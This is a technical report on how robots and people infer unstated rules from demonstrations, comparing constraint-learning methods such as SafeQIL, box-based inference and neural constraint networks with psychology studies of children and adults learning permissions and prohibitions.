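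But φ measures how familiar a state is, which doesn't establish whether it is permitted. The short aisle and the long aisle are both missing from the driver's trips, so both look unfamiliar, even though the trips are strong evidence of a rule against only one of them. SafeQIL is therefore close to default-unsafe in how it judges probability, though it acts more flexibly. φ also depends on the learner's behavior. If the learner copies the demonstrators perfectly, the discriminator can't tell the two apart, and its best output is 0.5 for every state.

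SafeQIL also has a second mechanism that limits optimism. For each unfamiliar state, it finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the long-run reward from there. If its estimate for an action in the unfamiliar state is higher, training lowers that estimate.

### Benchmark results for SafeQIL

The researchers tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, two with a simple point-shaped robot and two with a car. They recorded 40 human demonstrations of each task, none of which broke a rule. The table gives the average reward followed by the average cost, which measures rule-breaking. VICRL infers constraints with a neural network, and the imitation learner earns reward only for resembling the demonstrations.

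| Task | No constraints | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot: reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot: circle | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car: press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car: push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 7.5 / 0 |

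SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92% compared with the unconstrained learner. It still did much worse than the human demonstrators, who broke no rules and earned more reward on every task except the circle. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both car tasks. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, though only barely on one of them, and it lost much more reward on both car tasks.

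The best learner depends on how much reward one would give up to avoid a unit of cost. On the button task, SafeQIL is the best of the four learners in the table only if one unit of cost is as bad as losing between 0.14 and 0.29 units of reward. Below that range, imitation or learning without constraints does better, and above it, VICRL does. The range is uncertain because SafeQIL's cost on the task varied widely over the three training runs, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

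The researchers also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on the goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the average cost rose from 34 to 45 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 1.1. Without the cap based on similar demonstrated states, the average cost fell slightly, to 29, but results varied much more between runs. The penalty seems to contribute most to keeping the robot safe, while the cap makes training more consistent.

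More demonstrations generally made the balance between reward and cost worse here, although they should help a cautious learner by making more of the permitted states familiar. With eight times as many demonstrations of the goal task, SafeQIL's cost plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than that of the learner with no constraints. The researchers suspect that the human demonstrator's style drifted between recording sessions, which paired similar states with conflicting actions.

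## Which default do people adopt when they learn rules?

People face the robot's problem whenever they learn new rules. A new employee, for example, is told a few dos and don'ts and then wants to do something that nobody mentioned. A *closure principle* is the assumption a learner makes about actions that no rule mentions. The learner can assume that anything no rule forbids is permitted (*natural liberty*) or that anything no rule permits is forbidden (*residual prohibition*). These are the default-safe and default-unsafe conventions, applied to rules taught in words.

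In *Unspoken Rules*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus (2018) found that the default people adopt depends on how they learn the rules. People who learned a list of prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was permitted, and those who learned a list of permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden.

### The Rules of Mice

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others from a book that "has only two rules". Half of the participants read rules that allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read rules that forbade both visits. Everyone then rated from 1 to 6 how permitted, obligatory and forbidden it was to visit the green barn. Another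 40 adults read a version in which mice had to visit the red and yellow barns.

| The two rules | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two groups had read nothing about who may enter the green barn, yet they reached nearly opposite conclusions. The third group leaned towards judging the action permitted, though its rating was not significantly above the scale's midpoint.

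The effect of permissions was weaker in some earlier experiments. In the first two studies in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions answered differently from chance, but people who learned permissions did not. A later study with 93 participants found a large difference between the two groups. In that study, people who learned a mixture of permissions and prohibitions answered very differently from the permission group but only slightly differently from the prohibition group, so people seem to lean towards liberty when the rules are of both kinds. Nichols and Gaus also found this bias, and found that people are less inclined to infer liberty if the action could cause harm.

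A demonstration is more like a permission than a prohibition. The forklift driver's trips show that the middle aisle is allowed, but the driver never says that anything is closed. If people treated the trips as a lesson, we would expect many to conclude that the long aisle is off limits. Whether they would be right depends on whether the driver meant the trips as a lesson.

### Why a teacher's silence is stronger evidence

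Nichols and Gaus explain their results by *pedagogical sampling*, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and picks the most informative examples. Such a teacher would have mentioned the green barn if it were an exception to the pattern. Some participants reasoned this way. One, quoted by Gaus and Nichols, assumed that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that".

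The likelihood ratio from the three warehouse trips can express the same idea. The entry probability now becomes the chance that the learner would have seen or heard about a place if it were permitted. A teacher may also name forbidden places, so the formula needs a second chance:

likelihood ratio = (1 − chance of a mention if forbidden) / (1 − chance of a mention if permitted)

Suppose again that the learner knows the short aisle is closed and gives the long aisle a 10% chance of being forbidden. If the long aisle were open, an instructor showing a new driver the permitted aisles would include it, say, 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that the long aisle is forbidden when the learner has seen or heard nothing about it.

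| Source of the examples | Chance of a mention if permitted | Chance of a mention if forbidden | Likelihood ratio | Probability forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary working trip | 0.018 | 0 | 1.018 | 10.2% |
| Tour of the permitted aisles | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 53% |
| The same tour, with an even chance that it ended early | 0.45 | 0 | 1.8 | 17% |
| List of forbidden aisles | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
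| Tour that covers both kinds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

One tour that leaves out the long aisle is as strong evidence of a prohibition as 127 working trips that avoid it. If the instructor lists forbidden aisles instead, leaving out the long aisle is equally strong evidence that it is open. In the last row, the omission isn't evidence either way, so the learner keeps the prior. People who learned mixed rules may therefore lean towards liberty because they already believed that most actions are permitted. Potential harm could weaken that lean by making a rule more probable or by making a violation worse, and the reported result doesn't distinguish between the two.

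The mouse experiments also gave participants an unusually strong reason to draw conclusions from what the rules left out, because the story stated that the book had only two rules. A robot learning from recorded trips has no assurance that the recordings are complete.

### How a teacher chooses what to show

The figure of 90% was an assumption, but a model of the teacher can supply one. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) set out such a model in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, a study of how children explore toys. The learner updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and the teacher favours examples that make the learner believe the truth:

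chance of showing an example ∝ learner's belief in the truth after seeing it

Suppose a toy has a tube that squeaks and a second tube that might light up, and a child thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. A teacher who knows that both tubes work can demonstrate the squeak alone, which leaves the child's belief in the light at 10%, or demonstrate both, which raises it to 100%. If the teacher chooses in proportion to these probabilities, they show the squeak alone one time in 11. A teacher who shows only the squeak therefore lowers the child's probability for the light from 10% to 1%.

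The same model gives a weaker result for the warehouse. A new driver who is 90% confident that the long aisle is open has less need to see it demonstrated, so the instructor would leave it out 47% of the time even if it were open. The omission therefore raises the probability that the aisle is forbidden only from 10% to 19%. Repeating the calculation so that the learner and teacher each anticipate the other's reasoning raises it to at most 20%. A teacher's silence is thus strong evidence against something the learner thought unlikely, such as a hidden function, but weaker evidence against something the learner took for granted.

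### Preschoolers and a squeaking toy

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the model on 85 preschoolers in a science museum. Their toy, built from coloured pipes, had four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror. In one condition, the experimenter announced "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. In a second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. In a third, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. In a fourth, the children saw no function. Each child then played alone with the toy.

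| What the child saw | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 68% | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 53% | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 38% | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No function | – | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Children who had a complete lesson explored least. In the interrupted lesson, the experimenter gave the same demonstration and addressed the child in the same friendly way, but the child had no reason to think the experimenter had finished. Children seem to have taken this into account, as recommended in the third row of the warehouse table.

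A second experiment, with 64 children, varied who received the lesson. Children found few other functions after a lesson given to them (0.50 on average) or after overhearing one given to another child (0.75). They found more if they overheard a lesson given to an adult (1.31), or if the experimenter squeaked the toy while telling herself she liked doing so (1.00). According to Bonawitz and colleagues, children assume that another child knows about as much as they do, so they expect a lesson for that child to cover what they need too. The researchers couldn't rule out that children paid less attention when the lesson was for a parent.

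The adult squeaking the toy for her own enjoyment is the closest parallel to a driver at work. She knew the toy and acted deliberately, but she wasn't choosing an example for anyone. Children who watched her did not assume that squeaking was all the toy could do.

These experiments measured children's beliefs about what a toy can do. Nobody suggested that the other pipes were off limits, and in the first experiment the experimenter invited every child to work out how the toy worked. A child who ignores a pipe because it probably does nothing is like a driver who thinks an aisle is useless, not one who thinks it is forbidden. The children's inference was also reasonable but wrong, because the experimenter had deliberately not shown them three of the toy's functions.

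*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) partly confirmed the result with 148 preschoolers. An adult either demonstrated a toy's function or waited until the child discovered one. In the teaching conditions, the adult then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" Children tried 4.4 kinds of action after a taught demonstration and between 5.8 and 6.2 in the other three experimental conditions. The adult's remark didn't noticeably narrow exploration when the child had found the function alone, which fits pedagogical sampling, since no teacher had picked the example. The number of other functions children found showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

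### Inferring a rule from one action

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) came closer to measuring belief in a prohibition. Its two experiments each tested 48 three-year-olds. An adult took two objects out of a bag and did something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with the other. A third of the children saw the adult make eye contact and say "Look!" first, a third saw a stranger do the action deliberately at another table, and a third saw the stranger seem to do it by accident. A puppet that had been asleep then got the same result in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected. In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, so that nothing would suggest they had a proper use.

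| The adult's action | Trials with a protest, out of four: first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate, by a stranger | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Apparently accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested more after a deliberate action than after an accident, and teaching made no significant difference. With only 16 children per group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of teaching. Still, many children objected to the puppet's method when nobody had taught them anything.

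Pedagogical sampling can't justify that objection. A stranger who plays with a piece of bark for a few seconds would almost certainly not show the puppet's method even if it were acceptable, so its absence is barely evidence of a rule. Schmidt and colleagues describe the children as leaping from what someone did to what everyone ought to do, which this report calls a false prohibition. But the study counted a protest even if the child only told the puppet "You can slide it like this!" or silently demonstrated the adult's method, and a child might do either without believing that the puppet had broken a rule.

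Young children also lean towards prohibition when they learn rules in words. Stegall and colleagues told a simpler version of the mouse story to 103 children aged four to six. After two permissions, 23 of 34 children said it was not okay to enter the green barn, and after two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. Both results match the direction of the adults' answers, though the first fell just short of significance. After two obligations, 23 of 33 children said the green barn was not okay, whereas adults had leaned the other way. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about unmentioned actions until the age of five. The youngest children may therefore default to prohibition even when a teacher's silence suggests that an action is allowed.

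### Does silence permit in law?

Legal systems also need a way to handle actions that no rule mentions. A closure rule that permits whatever the law doesn't forbid lets a judge decide a case on which the statutes are silent. Without such a rule, the judge may have no legal answer. Capps (2025) examines closure rules as gap fillers in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* Most American legal scholars believe that the law sometimes runs out, and that judges must then decide on other grounds. Capps tentatively argues that neither silence nor vagueness makes the law run out.

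Philosophers disagree about which closure rule a society should adopt. Gaus and Nichols favour natural liberty because it lets people try new things in a changing society, much as a default-safe robot can take on new tasks. They read critics such as Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo as objecting that this exempts liberty from the justification that equality and other values need. An outsider can't use these arguments to work out which rule a particular society has adopted.

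Written rules may also omit something that everyone takes for granted. Gaus and Nichols recall a one-day cricket match in 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie. The Australian captain had the bowler roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit it far enough. Officials ruled that this was allowed, but the uproar eventually involved the Australian prime minister. A learner who had only the rule book would have correctly inferred that the rules permitted the delivery, but would have misjudged what players would accept.

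### Was the driver working or teaching?

The experiments with adults support a default that depends on how the examples were chosen. A tour of permitted places favours treating the rest as forbidden, while a list of forbidden places favours treating the rest as permitted. Recordings of someone at work favour neither default, and a place missing from them suggests a prohibition only if the person's goals would have taken them there. How bad a mistake would be still affects what the robot should do, but it doesn't change the evidence about what is forbidden.

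Demonstrations for robots can fall between work and teaching. If a site manager asks the driver to record every aisle the robot may use, a missing aisle is probably closed. If the manager asks for a few good trips to the packing table, the driver is teaching a task and has no reason to include the long aisle. A learner that mistakes the second set of recordings for the first would assign a 53% probability to a rule against that aisle, when one trip justifies only 10.2%. The trips may look identical in both cases, so the manager should save the request with the recordings.

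## How do state and feature constraints differ in what they rule out?

A learner has to assume what form the rules can take, even if it knows how someone chose the demonstrations. A site manager might close particular spots, which is a state constraint, or ban driving on wet floor anywhere, which is a feature constraint. The same missing visits can be weak evidence for the state constraint and much stronger evidence for the feature constraint, and the two forbid different places. The designer's choice of hypothesis class determines which of them the learner can infer.

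### Cells, moves and features

Scobee and Sastry represent every constraint as a set of state-action pairs. A state constraint contains every action from one state, and an action constraint contains the same action in every state. A feature constraint contains every pair that has some property, such as a wet floor. On their nine-by-nine grid with eight moves, these sets differ greatly in size.

| Constraint | Pairs it forbids | Behaviour that refutes it |
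|---|---|---|
| One move from one cell | 1 | That move from that cell |
| One cell | Up to 8 | Any move from that cell |
| One move everywhere | Up to 81 | That move from any cell |
| A feature shared by 20 cells | Up to 160 | Any move from any of the 20 cells |

Forbidding one state can also rule out earlier states that lead only to it. When actions have predictable results, Scobee and Sastry also forbid any action that leads to a state with no permitted way out, and repeat this until there are no more such actions to forbid. For example, if trucks can't reverse, closing the last cell of a one-way aisle closes the whole aisle.

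### Twenty wet cells

Suppose 20 cells of the warehouse floor are wet. A driver with no constraints would enter each of them in 1% of runs and would never enter two in the same run, so 20% of runs would cross wet floor. The driver we observe makes ten runs and avoids all 20 cells. The likelihood ratio for a ban on any one cell is 0.99⁻¹⁰, or 1.11, while the ratio for a ban on wet floor is 0.8⁻¹⁰, or 9.3.

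| Rule | Entry probability | Ratio after ten runs | Probability after ten runs, starting from 1% | Runs needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wet cell is forbidden | 1% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 751 |
| Wet floor is forbidden | 20% | 9.3 | 8.6% | 34 |

If each cell has its own constraint, the learner can infer almost nothing about one wet cell from evidence about another. A single constraint on the wet feature lets the learner combine the evidence from all wet cells.

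The pooling comes from the prior. The ten runs are equally probable whether the 20 cells are closed one by one or wet floor is banned, because both remove the same trajectories. But if each cell has an independent 1% prior chance of being closed, the chance that all 20 are closed is 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas a learner with a wet-floor feature might give the ban a 1% chance. Including a feature in the hypothesis class means assuming that certain cells may be open or closed together.

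Evidence that a feature is permitted also applies to every cell with that feature. If an obedient driver crosses one wet cell on the eleventh run, that refutes the ban on wet floor for all 20 cells. A learner with one constraint per cell would clear only the cell that the driver crossed. The grid program of Chou and colleagues also works if its cells divide the range of a feature, such as the slope of the ground, instead of the ground itself. They used it to learn a feature constraint from one demonstration.

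Scobee and Sastry's search tends to select broad constraints because it picks the candidate with the highest entry probability. Every run that enters a wet cell also crosses wet floor, so the wet-floor feature's entry probability is at least as high as that of any wet cell. In their grid test, the search chose a feature first, then an action, then individual states. With their usual threshold, it would ban wet floor after one run that avoided it, when the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, but it would never ban just one wet cell, however many runs avoided that cell.

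### When the feature is only out of the way

Pooling can produce large errors if the cells that share a feature are also out of the way. Suppose the 20 wet cells lie along a cold wall behind the racks, where water condenses. Drivers seldom go there because the turn is awkward, but the nominal model ignores this and gives each cell a 1% chance of being entered, when the true chance is 0.1%. After 100 runs without a visit, the learner calculates a ratio of 2.7 for a single cell instead of 1.1, a fairly harmless error. For the ban on wet floor, it calculates about five billion instead of 7.5.

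The false prohibition then applies beyond the wall. If a pipe leaks in the middle aisle, the robot stays out because the aisle is now wet, even though the driver used it every day.

A learner with the correct entry probabilities would avoid this error, but it could still extend a rule to places for which it has no evidence. Suppose 20% of unconstrained runs would cross one wet cell on a good route, and none would enter the other 19. Ten runs that avoid wet floor again give a ratio of 9.3 for a ban on all wet floor, but they give the same ratio for a rule against only that cell. Only the prior can favour one rule over the other, because the runs contain no evidence about the other 19 cells.

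The learner faces the same problem with two features that occur in the same cells. If the wet cells are also the only unlit ones, the learner cannot tell from any run whether wet floor or unlit floor is forbidden. Once someone repairs the lights, only a ban on wet floor would still rule out those cells.

### Actions, and actions in particular places

Evidence for an action constraint adds up across all the places where the action could have occurred. Suppose a driver with no constraints would reverse exactly once in one run out of five and never in the others, with each of 40 cells equally likely. Ten runs without reversing then give a likelihood ratio, relative to no constraint, of 9.3 for "reversing is forbidden" but only 1.05 for "reversing is forbidden in this cell".

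Now suppose the real rule bans reversing only beside the pedestrian crossing. Eventually the driver reverses at the loading dock, which shows that reversing isn't banned everywhere. A learner that considers only action constraints then concludes that the robot may reverse beside the crossing too. State constraints can't express the rule either, because the driver goes forwards through the cells beside the crossing, which shows that those cells are permitted.

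Constraints on state-action pairs can express a rule against reversing near pedestrians, but inferring each one takes a great many runs. A feature for "reversing near pedestrians" would also express the rule, and it would pool evidence across those pairs. Scobee and Sastry's method allows such a feature because its features can depend on state and action together, but someone must have thought of the feature beforehand.

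### Learning from permitted examples alone

A learner could ignore the driver's goals and use only what the driver did. Learning theorists call this learning from positive examples. The same lack of negative examples arises with medical records, which list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that a patient doesn't have it.

In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner that receives only correct sentences can eventually settle on the right language. A later example will expose a guess that is too small, but no correct example can contradict one that is too large. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can avoid getting stuck on too large a guess. Every candidate set must have a *telltale*, a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. Two opposite corners are enough if the permitted floor must be a box, but if it can be any set of cells,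 the telltale must include every permitted cell.

Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces in the 1970s and described them by their boundaries, the smallest and largest sets that fit the examples. When all the examples are permitted, the smallest set comes from the *closure*, which is the overlap of all the candidate permitted sets that contain every visited state. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain that the closure lies inside the true set if the true set is one of the candidates. Any state outside the closure is forbidden under at least one rule that fits the examples.

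A class is *closed under intersection* if the overlap of any of its sets is also in the class. The closure is then a possible permitted set, and the unique smallest one. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) lists boxes and intersections of half-spaces among the classes with this property.

Suppose a floor has 100 cells in ten rows of ten, and the recordings show the driver in only three of them: column 2, row 3; column 7, row 4; and column 5, row 9.

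| What the permitted set can be | Smallest permitted set | Cells it permits | Cells left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of cells | The visited cells | 3 | 97 |
| A convex set | The triangle between them | 17 | 83 |
| A box | Their bounding box | 42 | 58 |

A default-unsafe learner would forbid everything in the last column. CoCoRL's convex hull applies the second row of this table to the average features of policies instead of positions on a floor. Bans on features also have a smallest permitted set, which contains every state whose features have all appeared in demonstrations. If the only features are "wet" and "unlit", and the driver has crossed unlit floor but never wet floor, every dry cell is permitted, including cells nobody has visited.

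### How many examples does the smallest set need?

For boxes on a flat floor, if the examples contain 349 independent positions, there is a more than 95% chance that their bounding box leaves out at most 5% of the driver's future positions. To show this, we draw a strip along each of the four sides of the true box, each containing 1.25% of the driver's positions. If the examples include a position in every strip, their bounding box can leave out only positions in the strips, which together contain at most 5%. The chance that 349 positions miss at least one strip is below 5%.

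For classes closed under intersection in general, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the error the designer accepts, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest group of states that the class can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. It is 4 for boxes on a flat floor and 100 for arbitrary sets on a floor of 100 cells.

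These figures overstate how well the method would work for a robot with new tasks. Successive positions on one trip aren't independent, so a trip provides much less evidence than the same number of independent positions would. More importantly, forbidding a permitted position affects the error only if the driver would normally go there. The learner could forbid the whole long aisle with almost no effect on the error, because the driver would rarely have gone there.

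Balas Natarajan studied learners that must never label a forbidden state as permitted. According to *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025), he proved that such learning is possible exactly when d is finite and the class always contains a smallest set that fits the examples. Some simple classes fail the second condition. If drivers must stay on one side of an unknown straight line, the closure of their positions is a convex hull, which isn't one side of any line. A robot can still stay within the hull, so the difficulty arises only if the learner must output a rule of the original form.

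Natarajan conjectured that the same condition determines when those stricter learners can keep both kinds of error rare. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues disproved this. Some classes without a smallest set are learnable if the learner picks at random from a short list of rules that fit the examples, provided that few rules on the list permit any given state outside the closure. The learner is then unlikely to wrongly permit any particular state, but the rule it picks may still permit some forbidden states. A robot that can use the closure directly therefore has little reason to pick a rule at random.

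Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a learner could manage without the random choice. This problem arises only with a very large infinite set of states, never on a grid.

### The largest permitted set is everything

In each row of the table above, the largest permitted set is the whole floor. A rule that forbids nothing fits any collection of permitted examples, so a default-safe learner given only permitted examples will never forbid anything.

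Default-safe learning therefore depends on negative evidence, which here comes from the reward. If an optimal driver did not take a route with higher reward, some part of the floor must be forbidden. There may still be no single largest set of cells that the learner could permit. On the five-by-five grid, for example, it could permit either of the two undecided cells but not both.

Knowing what the driver wanted, by contrast, doesn't change the smallest permitted set, so it doesn't help a default-unsafe learner. The true permitted set already leaves out at least one state on each better route, and the smallest set lies inside the true set, so it leaves out that state too. This holds as long as the permitted sets are closed under intersection.

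### Box-shaped prohibitions

Knowing the reward does help if the forbidden region is a box. Suppose a wall has 20 numbered doors, and the site closes one unbroken block of them. The travel time through each door varies with the day's traffic. A driver who always takes the fastest open door uses door 5 on one trip, when only door 8 would have been faster, and door 15 on another, when only door 12 would have been faster.

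Doors 8 and 12 must be closed, so the block includes everything between them. It can't reach door 5 or door 15, so doors 1 to 4 and 16 to 20 must be open, although the driver never used them. From the two visits alone, the learner could have proved only that doors 5 and 15 were open, because the closed block might have been at either end of the wall.

Chou and colleagues developed this idea in their 2019 method, which describes the forbidden region with a few numbers, such as the limits of a box in each dimension. As in their grid method, a solver checks whether a state is forbidden under every rule that fits the data, or permitted under every one. With a box, the solver can often prove that an unvisited state is permitted, which it could never do on a grid.

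Positions in a real workspace are continuous, so the program can't test them all. It starts from a chosen state and finds the smallest cube around it that contains a state permitted by some consistent rule. Every state in any smaller cube around that starting point is proved forbidden. For example, the nearest doors to door 10 that might be open are 7 and 13, so doors 8 through 12 are closed. The program repeats this from other starting points and does the equivalent for permitted states, which produces volumes that a planner can use directly.

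When there is a single forbidden box, the program can find the region proved forbidden more quickly. That region is the overlap of all the consistent boxes, which is also a box, so a binary search in each dimension finds its limits. The region proved permitted is everything outside every consistent box. It is harder to describe because the permitted sets are no longer closed under intersection.

Chou and colleagues tested the method on problems too large for a grid. In one, a robot arm had to keep its gripper within limits on three position coordinates and three angles. A grid with ten cells per dimension would have a million unknowns, but a box has only 12. The method recovered the limits almost exactly from seven simulated optimal demonstrations. In another test, it recovered a drone's limits on three rates of rotation from two demonstrations.

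A third test had a robot push a block around a forbidden area. The program couldn't change a short part of the block's path in isolation, so it couldn't narrow a violation down to one state. The researchers call the problem "very ill-posed" without an assumed shape for the forbidden area. When they assumed a box, two demonstrations were enough to classify some areas, all correctly. The researchers had picked informative demonstrations for these tests, so recordings from an ordinary day would probably prove less.

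### When the true rule is outside the class

The proofs about the doors are valid only if the site closed a single block of doors. If it closed only doors 8 and 12, the learner wrongly concludes that doors 9, 10 and 11 are closed too. If it closed door 2 as well as doors 8 to 12, the learner wrongly concludes that door 2 is open, and the robot may break a rule by using it. Neither mistake contradicts the two trips.

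The learner can avoid these mistakes by allowing for more blocks, but then it can prove much less.

| Rules in the class | Doors used | Proved closed | Proved open | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 5, 15 | 8–12 | 1–5, 15–20 | 4 doors |
| Up to two blocks | 5, 15 | 8, 12 | 5, 15 | 16 doors |
| Up to two blocks | 5, 10, 15 | 8, 12 | 1–5, 10, 15–20 | 6 doors |
| Any set of doors | 5, 10, 15 | 8, 12 | 5, 10, 15 | 15 doors |

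Chou and colleagues prove the general version of this. Everything the learner proves is correct if it allows for at least as many boxes as the true region needs, but with too few it may wrongly conclude that safe states are forbidden or that forbidden states are safe. When they don't know the number, they start with one box and add another only when no arrangement fits the data. A trip through door 10 would require a second box, because any single box that includes doors 8 and 12 also includes door 10.

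Their test with a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes to describe, shows the danger of stopping after too few demonstrations. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the method wrongly marked some permitted ground as proved forbidden. Fitting the third demonstration required a third box, which removed the error, though the method then proved less of the area than before. The older grid method made no such error on this obstacle, but it covered much less of the area.

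A diagonal obstacle was harder because no finite number of upright boxes matches it exactly. The method needed three boxes after one demonstration and six boxes after four.

Chou and colleagues also state that if the learner uses the fewest boxes that fit the data, each box overlaps the truly forbidden region. Their argument works if every lower-cost trajectory contains only one state that might be forbidden. But if a trajectory crosses one forbidden cell and one permitted cell that no demonstration visits, a single box around the permitted cell fits the data equally well and contains nothing forbidden.

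No amount of data can show that the learner has allowed for enough boxes, since part of the forbidden region may lie far from every demonstration. The user therefore has to set an upper limit on the number of boxes. A generous limit keeps the proofs valid but may leave the learner able to prove little.

Default-unsafe learning, which treats every undecided cell as unsafe, also needs the right class of candidate regions. Suppose the permitted floor is L-shaped, and a driver travels the full length of both arms. A learner limited to boxes would permit the whole bounding box, including the forbidden ground between the arms. A learner that allowed any set of cells would avoid this error, but the robot could then go only where the driver had been.

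## How does a neural network classify regions that no one visited?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the outputs fit the examples. It can approximate a forbidden region of almost any shape, so the designer doesn't have to choose between boxes, cells and features. A *constraint network* takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). It scores every state, even one unlike anything in the training data, and the score doesn't show whether any data support it.

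Training requires examples of both permitted and forbidden states. Demonstrations supply only permitted ones, so each method has to get forbidden examples elsewhere, and where it gets them largely determines which states the network classifies as forbidden.

### Forbidden examples from a reward-seeking program

Anwar and colleagues get them from a program that attempts the demonstrator's task without knowing the rules. Their method repeats three steps:

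1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network currently scores as forbidden.
2. Record some of the policy's trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the demonstrations and lower the scores of the policy's trajectories.

In the warehouse, the first policy takes the short aisle on 88% of trips. The driver never does, so the network lowers the aisle's score. The next policy avoids the short aisle and mostly takes the middle one, as the driver does.

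Step 3 comes from the Boltzmann likelihood. Let ζ(τ) be the product of the scores along a trajectory τ, and R(τ) its reward. Training maximises

average over demonstrations of [R(τ) + ln ζ(τ)] − ln Σ eᴿ⁽ᵗ⁾ ζ(t)

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory t. If all scores are exactly 0 or 1, this is the log-likelihood per demonstration that Scobee and Sastry started from. Nobody can compute the sum for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, but the direction in which to change the network requires only samples:

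average over demonstrations of ∇ln ζ(τ) − average over the policy's trajectories of ∇ln ζ(τ)

Here ∇ln ζ(τ) is the change to the network's numbers that raises ln ζ(τ) fastest.

Forbidding everything that was not demonstrated would still maximise the likelihood, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for scores below 1. They calculate this penalty only on the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories, so it does not directly affect the scores of states that appear in neither.

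### Visited by the expert, by the policy, or by neither

Training therefore affects a state's score in one of three ways:

| Who visited the state | Warehouse example | Direct effect of training on its score |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | Middle aisle | Demonstrations raise it, and any visits by the policy lower it |
| Only the policy | Short aisle | The policy's visits lower it |
| Neither | Sealed room | None |

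The score in the last row is pure extrapolation. Suppose the network draws a single straight boundary between the short aisle and the middle aisle. It then classifies the sealed room as forbidden if the room is on the short aisle's side, and as permitted if it is on the other side. A larger network can draw a more complicated boundary, but it has no more evidence about the room.

The long aisle can fall into either of the last two rows. Once the short aisle is closed, a Boltzmann policy takes the long aisle on 1.8% of trips. A batch of ten recorded trajectories has a 17% chance of including it, and a batch of 100 has an 84% chance. So whether the network receives the long aisle as a suspect example depends on the batch size set in the training program, even though the driver's trips are the same.

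States also move between rows during training. After the policy learns to avoid the short aisle, new batches contain no examples from it, so the network's score for the aisle can drift back towards "permitted". Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, call this "constraint forgetting". They ran the method of Anwar and colleagues on a simulated robot that had to go round an obstacle. By round 18 the network had found most of the forbidden area, by round 26 it had stopped marking part of that area as forbidden, and by round 30 the policy was breaking the rule. To prevent this, they store the most suspect states from each round and keep training on them.

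### A test that measured the wrong thing

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a small race track and two simulated robots. On the track, an agent could collect more reward by stepping back and forth on one golden tile than by driving around as intended. The robots, a cheetah with 18 state variables and an ant with 113, were not allowed to back up beyond a certain point. With the learned constraints, agents performed at expert level in all three tests. A plain classifier, which learned only to tell expert trajectories from the policy's, did much worse.

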